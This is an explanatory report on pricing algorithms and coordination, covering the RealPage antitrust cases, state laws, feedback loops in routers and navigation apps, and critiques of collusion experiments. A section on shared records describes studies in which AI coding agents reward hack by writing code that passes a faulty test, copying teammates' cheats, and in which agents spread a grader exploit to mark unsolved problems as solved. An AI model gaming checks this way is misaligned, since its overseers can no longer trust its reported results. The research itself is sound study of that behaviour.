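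The software probably does make pricing more efficient. A landlord who sets rents by rule of thumb may leave apartments empty in a weak market and undercharge in a strong one, and Harrington accepts that many firms would buy the software even if no competitor did. But efficiency does not rule out coordination. Harrington's 2026 article reports that a vendor can add a larger mark-up when its service is more useful, because a client that leaves to undercut the others also loses the service.

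The formula for $W$ illustrates this. Suppose half the firms subscribe and the vendor recommends cartel prices, so that subscribers average 113 and other firms 94. Pricing so far above the outsiders costs a subscriber about 374 in profit. If demand has a standard deviation of 20, the program's forecasts are worth 160, and the firm would do better to leave. With a standard deviation of 40, they are worth 640, so the firm would stay even though it could undercut everyone else. The forecasts that give the firm a legitimate reason to subscribe also discourage it from leaving the cartel.

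Anonymising the data addresses only part of the concern. Harrington argues that a client is very unlikely to work out a rival's confidential data from the prices the program recommends. If so, landlords do not learn one another's data, but the program can still use that data when it advises each of them.

Vendors also point out that clients can reject a recommendation. A client that regularly ignores high recommendations is competing, but prices can rise without full compliance. The American Antitrust Institute gives the example of a vendor that recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a market. A landlord who rejects the recommendation, but knows that competitors have probably received similar advice, can still safely raise rents by 10%.

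Harrington's figures also support this. If half the firms followed cartel recommendations and the other half ignored them, the followers would charge 28% more than the competitive price, and the others about 7% more. How free firms are to reject a recommendation also depends on how the software handles rejections. According to the Institute's summary of the government's complaint, RealPage made rejecting a recommendation difficult and time-consuming, and encouraged landlords to turn on auto-accept.

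### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Charging a high price or deciding to follow a rival's price does not by itself violate it. Every landlord that uses RealPage has a contract with RealPage, but a hub-and-spoke case also requires an agreement among the landlords, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel.

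A court can infer the rim from circumstantial evidence. Harrington's 2026 article gives the example of a vendor that tells each client its program will produce prices above the competitive level, urges the client to use them, and makes clear that the other clients are hearing the same thing. Such evidence is harder to interpret when the hub is a pricing vendor. It looks odd for a supplier of running shoes to keep discussing retail prices with shops, but clients pay a pricing vendor to discuss prices with them.

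Without such messages, plaintiffs look for "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. One is conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. Plaintiffs often say that giving confidential data to a shared vendor is such conduct. Harrington disagrees, because a firm can benefit from better pricing whether or not its rivals take part. Courts in the apartment cases have nevertheless accepted the plaintiffs' argument. They also noted that landlords allegedly raised rents even when this left apartments empty.

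European law can reach somewhat further because it also covers "concerted practices". In the *Eturas* case, the operator of a travel booking site sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on their discounts. The European Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from the cap, reported it or rebutted the presumption in some other way. Harrington argues that a firm is more culpable than those agencies if it pays for a program it knows is designed to reduce competition, because nobody imposed the program on it.

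In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on an antitrust challenge to pricing algorithms. The case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, concerned Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same software. *(Still) All About Algorithms*, a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the court upheld the dismissal. Without other evidence of an agreement, the hotels' separate decisions to use the software were lawful, even if each hotel knew that its competitors used it too. The licences did not require the hotels to accept recommendations, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

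The decision is narrower than it sounds. The plaintiffs had given up their hub-and-spoke claim by the time of the appeal, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide when a court may infer a rim. Trial courts have had to do that, and so far their decisions fit a pattern:

| Market and vendor | Alleged to use rivals' confidential data? | Alleged to recommend prices? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn | No | Yes | Dismissed |
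| Lots for mobile homes, Datacomp | Yes | No | Dismissed, December 2025 |
| Insurers' payments to doctors, MultiPlan | Yes | Yes | Allowed to proceed, June 2025 |
| Apartments, RealPage | Yes | Yes | Allowed to proceed |

Plaintiffs have done best when they could allege both pooled data and recommended prices. In those cases, the courts decided whether the complaint was plausible enough to continue, and did not find that rivals had actually conspired.

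### The RealPage settlements

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. The department and RealPage announced a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. Most of its terms deal with private data, and they are stricter when the software recommends a rent than when RealPage trains its models.

The software generally must not use private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. For a new building, it can use data from another owner's building only if that building is in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may use market surveys from before 30 September 2024 to a limited extent. Private data used for training must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease. The existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data must not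 distinguish areas smaller than the country.

RealPage must also stop obstructing landlords who reject a recommendation. Each landlord has to set its own conditions for auto-accept, and any limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by up to 18 months. The settlement would last seven years, or four if the department decides oversight is no longer needed, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*. Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) reports that RealPage pays no financial penalty. The court has to approve the terms before they become a final judgment, but RealPage agreed to follow them in the meantime.

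The American Antitrust Institute sees two main gaps in the settlement. One is that it lets RealPage use data that landlords have gathered about their competitors and entered themselves. In a market with only a few large landlords, one of them could collect the others' plans and enter them all. In its filing, the Justice Department partly answers this concern by saying that RealPage may not share such data through its products. But a ban on sharing would not necessarily stop the software from using the data to advise the landlord who entered it.

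The more serious gap is that the settlement restricts the data behind a recommendation much more than the recommendation itself, so RealPage could still use a common pricing rule that advises every client to charge more than the competitive price. This makes the settlement a useful test of what kept rents high. If it was pooled private data, rents in client buildings should fall relative to other buildings once the software stops using that data. If a common rule was the main cause, they may barely change. The Institute wants the department to keep watching rents and to reopen the case if they stay too high.

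Tenants brought their own cases, which a federal court in Tennessee handled together. Citing a filing of 15 October 2026, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court approved the settlements. The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, and they have until 29 January 2027 to claim. The companies that settled are landlords and property managers, and they deny wrongdoing. The site's list of these companies does not include RealPage.

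Nine states, including California, Illinois and Tennessee, are still suing RealPage. RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made the states' claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The court refused to dismiss the case around the start of October 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The landlord LivCor has settled with a group of states for $7 million and agreed to stop using other landlords' private data to set rents.

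The District of Columbia has a separate case against RealPage and several landlords. The judge has cancelled the jury trial set for 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Kentucky is also suing on its own and has settled with the landlord Greystar, as Law360's *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case* reports. No court has yet decided after a trial whether RealPage and its clients broke the law.

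### New state laws

Some states have written rules for shared pricing software. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to recommend or influence a price, and it makes no exception for public data. The law prohibits using or distributing such software as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another firm into adopting the prices it recommends, but it does not ban all such software. California also made it easier to bring a case by no longer requiring plaintiffs to allege facts that rule out independent action.

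New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only rental housing but restricts the software more directly. Landlords may not set rents or lease terms with an algorithm that analyses information from several landlords, whether public or private. RealPage challenged the law in November 2025, arguing that it violates the constitutional rights to free speech and due process. Connecticut has had a similar ban since 1 January 2026 but allows software to use competitors' public data.

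The laws reflect different ideas of what the vendor does wrong. Connecticut's exception makes sense if the harm comes from pooling confidential data. New York's broader ban is easier to justify if the harm comes from a common pricing rule, because public data may be enough to cause it, but the ban may also prohibit software that merely helps a landlord keep up with the market.

### When there is no hub

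When two sellers' separate programs learn to keep prices high, the sellers have no vendor in common and may never have exchanged a message, so their conduct is probably lawful under Section 1. *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* (Fisher, 2026) traces the difficulty to an old dispute. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, argued that when one firm raises its price and the others match it, they have in effect made and accepted an offer. Donald Turner, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, held that courts had no workable remedy because a judge cannot set reasonable prices for a whole market or order firms to ignore their competitors' prices.

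Fisher, a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, believes that shared software solves this problem because a court can order firms to stop using it. That remedy works for RealPage but not for two sellers with separate programs. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, would go further and treat algorithmic tacit collusion as an unlawful agreement where it depends on an inefficient mechanism that a court could remove in practice. This approach would require neither private data nor a shared intention. Such a mechanism is hard to find, however, when the programs only read public prices and respond to them.

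California's law also leaves the question open. It could cover two shops that license the same repricing tool, because its definition includes public data, but someone would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. If each shop has built its own program, there may be no common algorithm for the law to apply to.

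## The view that joint movement is feedback, with no strategy behind it

Control theorists and network engineers explain joint behaviour without appealing to a vendor, learning or a common goal. Systems that react to data their own actions have changed can synchronise or oscillate together, even if each follows a fixed rule and gains nothing from the result.

### Routers that fell into step

Internet routers, which pass data between networks, send each other regular messages about which routes are available. In 1988, Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson observed routers on a local network at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, each of which sent such a message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, all the routers were sending their messages at the same moment. Network designers had usually assumed that messages from separate machines would stay spread out.

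*The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) used a model to show that the routers probably synchronized because of how their timers restarted. A router restarted its timer only after it had finished handling its own message and any others that arrived in the meantime. Suppose each message takes 0.11 seconds to handle. Router A's timer runs out, and router B's runs out 0.05 seconds later. Each now has two messages to handle, its own and the other's. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A began and restart their timers at that moment. They keep sending together until small random variations pull them more than 0.11 seconds apart.

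A group also tends to grow. Ten routers in step take 1.1 seconds to handle their messages, so their cycle is about a second longer than a lone router's. Each round, the group sends its messages later relative to the other routers, and those whose send times it reaches join it. In one simulation of 20 routers, small groups formed and broke up for most of a day before one grew large enough to bring in the rest.

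Messages change abruptly from scattered to synchronised when the number of routers passes a threshold. The calculated threshold was 9 routers when each timer varied at random by up to 0.11 seconds either way, and 22 when it varied by up to 0.3 seconds. Routers in a network below the threshold drift apart even if they start in step, while those in a larger network end up in step however they start. Floyd and Jacobson regard the exact thresholds as rough, but because the change is abrupt, a trial with a few machines may give no indication of how a slightly larger network will behave.

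Their remedy was to have each router wait a random time between half and one and a half times the normal interval, which breaks up the groups. Random delays in home chargers use the same idea. Restarting the timer at once, whatever else the router is doing, would also remove the link between the machines, but routers that started together, for example after a power cut, would then stay synchronized.

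It is less clear how much harm synchronisation did. In the conference version of the paper, Floyd and Jacobson (1993) blamed synchronised messages for data losses that recurred every 90 seconds on a New England network. In the 1994 version they still attributed the losses to routing messages, but said there was no direct evidence that synchronisation was involved. The Berkeley routers shared a protocol, so they are an example of separate machines synchronising, but not of heterogeneous systems doing so.

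### Two apps that are each stable alone

Systems can also disturb each other by correcting the same error twice. Suppose 400 cars use two routes, with 250 on route A and 150 on route B. Route A is then $d = 50$ cars above an even split, and the gap between the routes is $2d = 100$ cars. Each period, a navigation app moves a fraction $k$ of the gap from the fuller route to the emptier one. It moves $2kd$ cars, so the new imbalance is

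$$d_{\text{new}} = (1 - 2k)\,d$$

With $k = 0.6$, the app moves 60 cars and leaves route A 10 cars below an even split. It then moves 12 cars back, which leaves route A 2 cars above. The app overshoots each time, but the imbalance soon disappears.

Suppose two companies run such apps, each with $k = 0.6$ and neither aware of the other. Both apps measure a gap of 100 cars and each moves 60, so 120 cars leave route A and it ends up 70 below an even split. Both apps then measure a gap of 140 and each moves 84 cars back, which puts A 98 above an even split. The swings grow until the apps run out of cars to move.

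With $n$ identical apps the multiplier is $1 - 2nk$, and the imbalance shrinks only if $nk$ is less than 1. Old data lowers the limit further. If a single app reads the imbalance from one period earlier, $k$ has to be below 0.5:

| Apps | $k$ for each | Age of the data | Imbalance on route A, period by period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | Current | 50, −10, 2, 0 |
| Two | 0.6 | Current | 50, −70, 98, −137 |
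| Two | 0.3 | Current | 50, −10, 2, 0 |
| One | 0.6 | One period old | 50, −10, −70, −58, 26, 96 |
| One | 0.3 | One period old | 50, 20, −10, −22, −16, −3 |

Either company could test its own app thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the swings come from the two apps' combined reaction. Halving both values of $k$ would stop them, but a company that sees only the total traffic can't easily tell whether its own rule or someone else's is the cause. An app that adjusted $k$ based on its results might eventually find a safe value, so the example applies best to fixed rules.

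The example passes the test for emergent coordination because neither app would have moved so many cars without the other. The same kind of amplification can happen when trading programs sell into a falling market, or when each car in a line brakes a little harder than the one ahead.

### Studies of navigation apps

Like the two apps, real navigation services give each driver the route that is best for that driver, and they do not cooperate with one another (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues, *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design*, 2017).

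Bianchin and Pasqualetti proved that drivers who follow such advice can keep swinging between two parallel highways indefinitely. In their model, cars leave a congested highway at a fixed maximum rate, however many are waiting. Let $r$ be the share of arriving cars that take the first highway, $z$ the amount by which traffic is denser on the second, and $\lambda$ the rate at which cars arrive. Then

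$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \lambda(1 - 2r), \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = r(1 - r)\,z$$

If fewer than half the cars take the first highway, the second fills up relative to it. Drivers then keep shifting towards the first highway for as long as the second is denser. By the time the densities are equal, far more than half the cars are heading for the first highway, so it becomes denser and the process reverses.

The proof depends on a quantity that never changes as the traffic evolves. With a sign slip in the published formula corrected, it is

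$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 - \lambda \ln\left[r(1 - r)\right]$$

Like a pendulum without friction, the traffic keeps returning to the state it started from, in swings that neither grow nor fade. When both highways are flowing freely, however, the swings fade because the denser highway also empties faster.

Real apps also work with slightly outdated information, because measurements take time to reach drivers and conditions change before drivers reach the road. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, modelled two identical roads on which drivers tend to choose whichever was faster some time ago. With a short delay, swings in traffic between the roads die out, but past a critical delay they grow until one road jams. Nearly every new driver then takes the other road, which jams as well. This can happen at traffic levels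 that the roads would carry easily if the information were current.

Averaging the travel times over a longer period can prevent the jam, but only when the delay is long. Krall and colleagues measured delays in multiples of the time needed to drive the empty road. At a delay of 10, averaging almost never did harm, and even short averages helped. At 5, only long averages helped. At 1, averaging always reduced the traffic the roads could carry, because an average is partly old information.

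Withholding the old data from some drivers also helped, because they could not overreact to data they did not receive. This weakened the total reaction, much as if the apps in the earlier example had used a smaller $k$. The researchers found the same mechanisms when they simulated individual cars on a five-by-five grid of streets. Up-to-date information improved traffic on that grid, so their argument for withholding information applies to stale data and not to navigation apps in general.

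Swings are not inevitable, however. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, proved that in a model where drivers respond at once to current travel times, traffic always settles. Bianchin and Pasqualetti's drivers change their habits gradually, which acts as a delay and probably explains the different result. Even when traffic settles, if many drivers follow the app closely, average travel time can rise and one route can attract more cars than it can admit. The rest queue at the entrance, even though the two routes together could carry everyone.

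Designers can make a system less prone to swings by weakening its reactions. Bianchin and Pasqualetti proved that traffic settles, under certain conditions, if the speed at which drivers react depends on congestion in the right way. They suggest that designers could achieve this by adjusting how often an app updates its advice. They also credit the apps with a benefit, since the balanced state in their model carries as much traffic as the network can take.

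Nearly all of this evidence is theoretical. Toso and colleagues supported their proofs with a commercial traffic simulator. Keimer and colleagues simulated a freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel streets, where travel times became equal once about 17% of drivers used an app. Only Bianchin and Pasqualetti compared a model of swings with road measurements. They used sensor data from two freeways in Southern California on a single day, 6 March 2020, and found the data consistent with their model. These data cannot establish that apps caused the pattern, because drivers without apps also avoid queues.

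The models of Bianchin and Pasqualetti, Krall and colleagues, and Toso and colleagues also treat app users as one population with the same information. They therefore leave out differences between apps, which matter most for separately designed systems. The arithmetic implies that two different apps could destabilise traffic together, but these studies do not test this.

### Behaviour that spreads through a shared record

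In the traffic examples, systems overcorrect an imbalance. Feedback can also work by imitation. One system's action appears in a shared record, others copy it, and the copies make further copying more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in AI agents that write code. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

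Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer. Agents in teams could open a file with the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

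When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated once the shared file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In the first round, when the file was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

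Vaid planted a cheat in the record and changed one feature at a time to isolate the record's effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Approval therefore made copying more likely but was not essential. Agents may have copied unapproved cheats partly because every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed.

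Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the others, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. Copying may not explain all of the increase, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, the share who cheated reached only 12%. Every agent followed the rule on a second problem.

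None of these groups is described as mixing different models. The team and network experiments all used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid then repeated the main conditions with other models, one at a time. A single accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed group might therefore include agents that do not pass the behaviour on, and the experiments do not show how far cheating would spread in such a group.

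Google DeepMind observed a similar spread in a live group of agents, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A hundred agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems and had solved 37 of them when one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. DeepMind says some agents adopted it in response to competitive pressure.

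These cases only partly fit the feedback view. The agents did not need to plan together, and nobody had to punish those that stayed honest. But they were all trying to pass the same kind of check, and they picked up a working method from one another, which is a kind of learning even though the models did not change. The routers fit the view better, since they had no goal involving one another's messages and nothing to imitate.

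### How to tell feedback from learned coordination

Learned coordination depends on punishment, which usually made undercutting unprofitable in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. A feedback loop also produces a response, but there is no reason to expect it to harm the system that caused the disturbance more than the others. For example, both navigation apps send their users into the same queues, whichever app started the swing.

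How much each system values the future should also matter only for learned coordination. A fixed rule that moves by 60% of the gap does not depend on future gains, so a change in its owner's patience would have no effect unless the owner also rewrote the rule.

The two views make opposite predictions about delay. If rivals need $L$ periods to respond to a price cut instead of one, the patience condition from the earlier section becomes

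$$\delta^L \ge \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^N}$$

In the four-seller market, the discount factor that sellers need to sustain high prices rises from about 0.56 to 0.75 when the response takes two periods. Very patient sellers could still keep prices high, but slower data should make this harder. In a feedback loop, by contrast, slower data can make a stable system unstable. An investigator who can vary the age of the data can therefore use it to help distinguish strategy from feedback, provided the systems have no time to learn new rules in between.

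Weakening every system's response is another way to distinguish feedback from strategy. If feedback causes the swings, they should end without retraining once the combined response falls below a threshold. A weaker response to price cuts would also undermine tacit collusion by making undercutting profitable, but prices would fall only after sellers discovered this. Random timing should break up synchronised routers but matter much less to sellers who can still see a price cut and respond later.

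The tests work less well when people choose a fixed rule for its effect on rivals. A program that matches every price cut can discourage undercutting as effectively as deliberate punishment would, and the resetting strategies in online shops raise the same difficulty. In such cases the program's behaviour may look like simple feedback, and the evidence of strategy is in why its makers chose the rule.

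## The view that coordination is mostly an artefact or too fragile to last

Sceptics accept that pricing programs in experiments often end up charging high prices, but they doubt that the programs have learned to coordinate, because flaws in the learning method can produce the same prices. They also doubt that the effect would last in a market with impatient firms, human managers and new competitors.

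### How a program gets stuck on a high price

Suppose two shops can each charge only 1.93 or 1.47, the monopoly and competitive prices from the two-seller market described earlier. A shop's profit per potential customer depends on both prices:

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Shop charges 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Charging 1.47 earns more whatever the rival does, so a program that counts only current profit and has no memory of past prices should settle on that price.

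Such a program keeps one profit estimate for each price. Suppose its estimate is 0.34 for the high price of 1.93 and 0.22 for the low price of 1.47, which it last tried when its rival was also charging 1.47. The program keeps charging 1.93 because that estimate is larger. With the rival now at 1.93, the low price would earn 0.37, but the program can discover this only by experimenting. At a learning rate of 0.15, one experiment raises the low price's estimate from 0.22 to about 0.24. Raising it above 0.34 takes ten experiments, provided the rival stays at 1.93. If both programs stop experimenting before then, both prices stay high.

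Neither program would retaliate against a price cut, because neither records the rival's prices. Each is just missing a chance to earn more. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that traded stored electricity and quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They showed that poor exploration could explain this without any sophisticated strategy.

### How two programs' errors line up

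Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that high prices can persist even if both programs keep experimenting. They call the cause "spontaneous coupling". The programs experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each program's profit depends on both prices.

In the two-price example, suppose experiments have raised both programs' estimates for the low price, 1.47, to 0.345. Both cut to that price at about the same time and earn only 0.22, which lowers the estimate to about 0.33. Their estimate for 1.93 is still 0.34, because neither charged it during the price war, so both return to it. In effect, each program has compared a market where both charge 1.93 with one where both charge 1.47. It has learned little about undercutting a rival that stays at 1.93.

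Banchio and Mantegazza analysed a game in which two players have $2 each and choose whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If $g$ is 1.8, each gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does, but a player who keeps the money while the other invests gets $3.80. Keeping the money always earns a player more, whatever the other does. Q-learning programs with no memory of past play still cooperated much of the time when $g$ was large, though they had occasional spells in which both kept their money.

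For programs with identical starting estimates, the researchers calculated how much random choice rules this out. Both programs end up keeping their money, wherever they start, if the share of random choices is at least

$$\varepsilon^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

Below this threshold, some starting estimates lead to cooperation. The threshold is 18% when $g$ is 1.2 and 67% when $g$ is 1.8, so ruling out cooperation takes far more experimentation when cooperation is very profitable. If $g$ is 1.8 and only 10% of choices are random, the formulas imply that coupled programs favour investing about 99% of the time.

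Buyers pay the higher price whether it comes from coupling or from a learned strategy, so a regulator has reason to care about both. But the cause affects how long the price is likely to last. A shop stuck at 1.93 could earn about 9% more by undercutting, at least until its rival responded, so it has a reason to buy a better program that it wouldn't have if it expected costly retaliation.

### Learning from prices not charged

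A better program might also learn from prices it did not charge. *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, compares programs that update only the estimate for the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. When the programs gave no weight to future profits, the second type priced competitively, while the first could come close to the monopoly price.

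The two-price example shows why. After both shops charge 1.93, the second type of program calculates that 1.47 would have earned 0.37 and raises its estimate for that price without trying it. Once both shops charge 1.47, it calculates that 1.93 would have earned only 0.12, so its estimate for the high price falls too and neither program goes back to it.

To do the calculation, a seller has to know how many customers it would have had at another price, and many sellers lack this information. A marketplace could supply some of it, and Banchio and Mantegazza show how an auction designer could give bidding programs enough feedback to prevent coupling.

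Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, add that Asker and colleagues programmed their algorithms to assume competitive behaviour from rivals. Collusion still emerged in settings where patience and memory made it feasible. Learning from untried prices therefore looks like a good remedy for coupling, but it does not remove the incentive to avoid price cuts when rivals retaliate.

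### Which programs retaliate

In their 2023 article, Calvano and colleagues set out to separate "genuine" collusion, which depends on retaliation, from "spurious" collusion, in which programs overlook a profitable price cut. They simulated two sellers of an identical product with a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2.

Some of the programs experimented at random, as in the original 2020 experiment. Others started with unrealistically high estimates of the profit from every price, tried a price until its estimate fell, and then moved to another. These programs stopped exploring once their estimates matched actual profits.

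Without memory, the programs that experimented at random almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07, while those with inflated starting estimates settled on much higher prices. When the programs could remember the last period's prices, those that experimented at random priced competitively if they gave little weight to future profit, but earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit if they gave it enough weight. Programs with inflated starting estimates charged high prices even when they gave future profit almost no weight.

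Poor exploration cannot easily explain why patient and impatient programs differ when they experiment in the same way. Forced price cuts also indicated that the random experimenters' high prices depended on retaliation, while those of the memoryless or impatient programs with inflated estimates did not.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel doubt that such price responses prove collusion. In the 2022 version of *Artificial Collusion*, they reduced the 2020 market to two prices so they could list every possible strategy. In about 43% of 1,000 runs, both programs learned to hold back and retaliate, and neither could have gained by changing its strategy. In nearly 4% of runs, both always charged the low price. The remaining 53% or so ended with strategies that were not best responses to each other. Yet both programs charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing did not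 come from stable strategies.

They also constructed a case in which the price-cut test gives the wrong answer. Both sellers' programs charge the low price only after seller A has undercut seller B. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses money overall if its discount factor is above about 0.27. This looks like punishment, but B could undercut A in every period and A's program would never respond.

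An investigator should force a price cut on each seller in turn. Den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing permanent price rises and cuts.

The exploration critique is still a valid warning about evidence, since neither a high collusion index nor a single price-cut test establishes that programs are colluding. But it does not fully explain the coordination, because stable retaliation appeared in more than two fifths of the sceptics' own runs.

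### Training that outlasts the market

Even programs that can learn to retaliate may learn too slowly. Hettich (2021) calculated in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the average training run in the 2020 experiment would take more than three years even at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's software interface allowed.

*Artificial Collusion* attributes the delay to the learning method. While a rival still prices mostly at random, retaliation cannot influence it, so a program gains nothing by refraining from undercutting. In the two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift became a stable strategy only after random choices fell below 29%, in period 12,308. After that, programs that still favoured the low price had to try the high one by chance in the same period, often several times. The probability of this in any one period fell from 2% to less than 0.01% by period 40,000.

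Reducing experimentation faster does not solve the problem. When the researchers made the rate of random choices fall a hundred times faster, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy became stable by period 123, but only about 1% of runs ended in collusive strategies.

A firm that discounts the future as heavily as the programs did would barely benefit from the eventual high prices. With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller's earnings after period 165 make up less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit. During the first 165 periods, the programs price almost entirely at random.

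Sellers that choose prices at random earn more than competing sellers would, but only because most of the 15 prices on their list are above the competitive price. When den Boer and colleagues centred the list on the competitive price, random pricing earned 22% less than competitive pricing.

A real firm that changes its prices often is far more patient from one period to the next, so profits several years away still matter to it. But in the two-price market, the share of runs with collusive strategies fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1, possibly because the programs then have to reach very large estimates of total future profit and stop experimenting before their estimates grow that large.

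The 2020 programs also started at the same moment with the same settings and price lists. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation seems to require an explicit cartel agreement.

These serious objections apply to Q-learning programs that start from scratch in a live market, but firms have other options. The language models described earlier kept prices high within 300 periods, without any training in the market. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which a different type of learning program reached genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. A firm can also write a retaliation rule by hand.

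Training a program in a simulator has limited promise because a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them, as den Boer and colleagues point out.

Den Boer and colleagues themselves expect that someone can build a practical colluding program, and they point to two designs that den Boer helped develop. They think such a program needs one part that colludes, another that competes, and a way to switch between them. They want any demonstration to use random demand that the sellers do not know in advance, to count profits over the whole period, and to avoid synchronised starts.

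Sceptics would also require the program to do well against different algorithms, because they expect such algorithms to compete with each other. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues in reply that slightly more complex programs, which learn to model their rivals, can overcome common objections of this kind.

The language-model evidence meets only some of these conditions. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues varied demand at random, but their two sellers ran the same model and started together.

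### People who undercut the software

A firm must also choose to use a pricing program and follow its advice. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this with 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam.

Pairs of participants sold an identical product that cost nothing to produce and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was 4 or less, and split equally if the prices matched. A price of 2 or below counted as competitive. Participants played five games with changing partners, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round.

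A third of the participants set prices themselves. Another third could hand over pricing to a program for a whole game, and the rest could use the program as an adviser and override it in any round. The program had already learned the strategy win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 until someone deviated, then charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1, and then returned to 4. Participants practised against it and saw figures on its past performance.

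When adoption meant handing over control, participants used the program 53% of the time on average, compared with 82% when they could override it. Adoption fell over the five games in both groups. The average market price, meaning the lower of the two sellers' prices, developed as follows:

| Group | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Program sets prices | 3.16 | 2.72 |
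| Program recommends prices | 2.09 | 2.22 |

When both sellers handed over control to the program, they always charged 4 and each earned 120 per round. In about a third of the mixed markets, where only one seller handed over control, the other participant undercut the program, charged 1 in the next round to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. The seller with the program earned 21 per round in those markets, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets.

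The person who starts the cycle does not gain from it either. Undercutting earns them 180 in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 105, so Normann and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a wish to beat the opponent. The undercutting discouraged further adoption, even though sellers who handed over control earned more on average than those who kept it, whatever their opponent chose.

In the advice group, participants followed a recommendation to charge 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. They also often ignored the advice to charge 1, which prolonged the punishment because the program waited for both sellers to charge that price. Even when both sellers had adopted the program, the market price averaged only about 2.5.

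This experiment is good evidence that a collusive program does not necessarily raise prices when people can decline or override it. However, the comparison group was also colluding by the end, with an average price of 3.12 in a market where competitive prices would be 2 or less. Two people can often collude without help, but four rarely can, so the experiment does not show what a program would do in a market where people normally compete.

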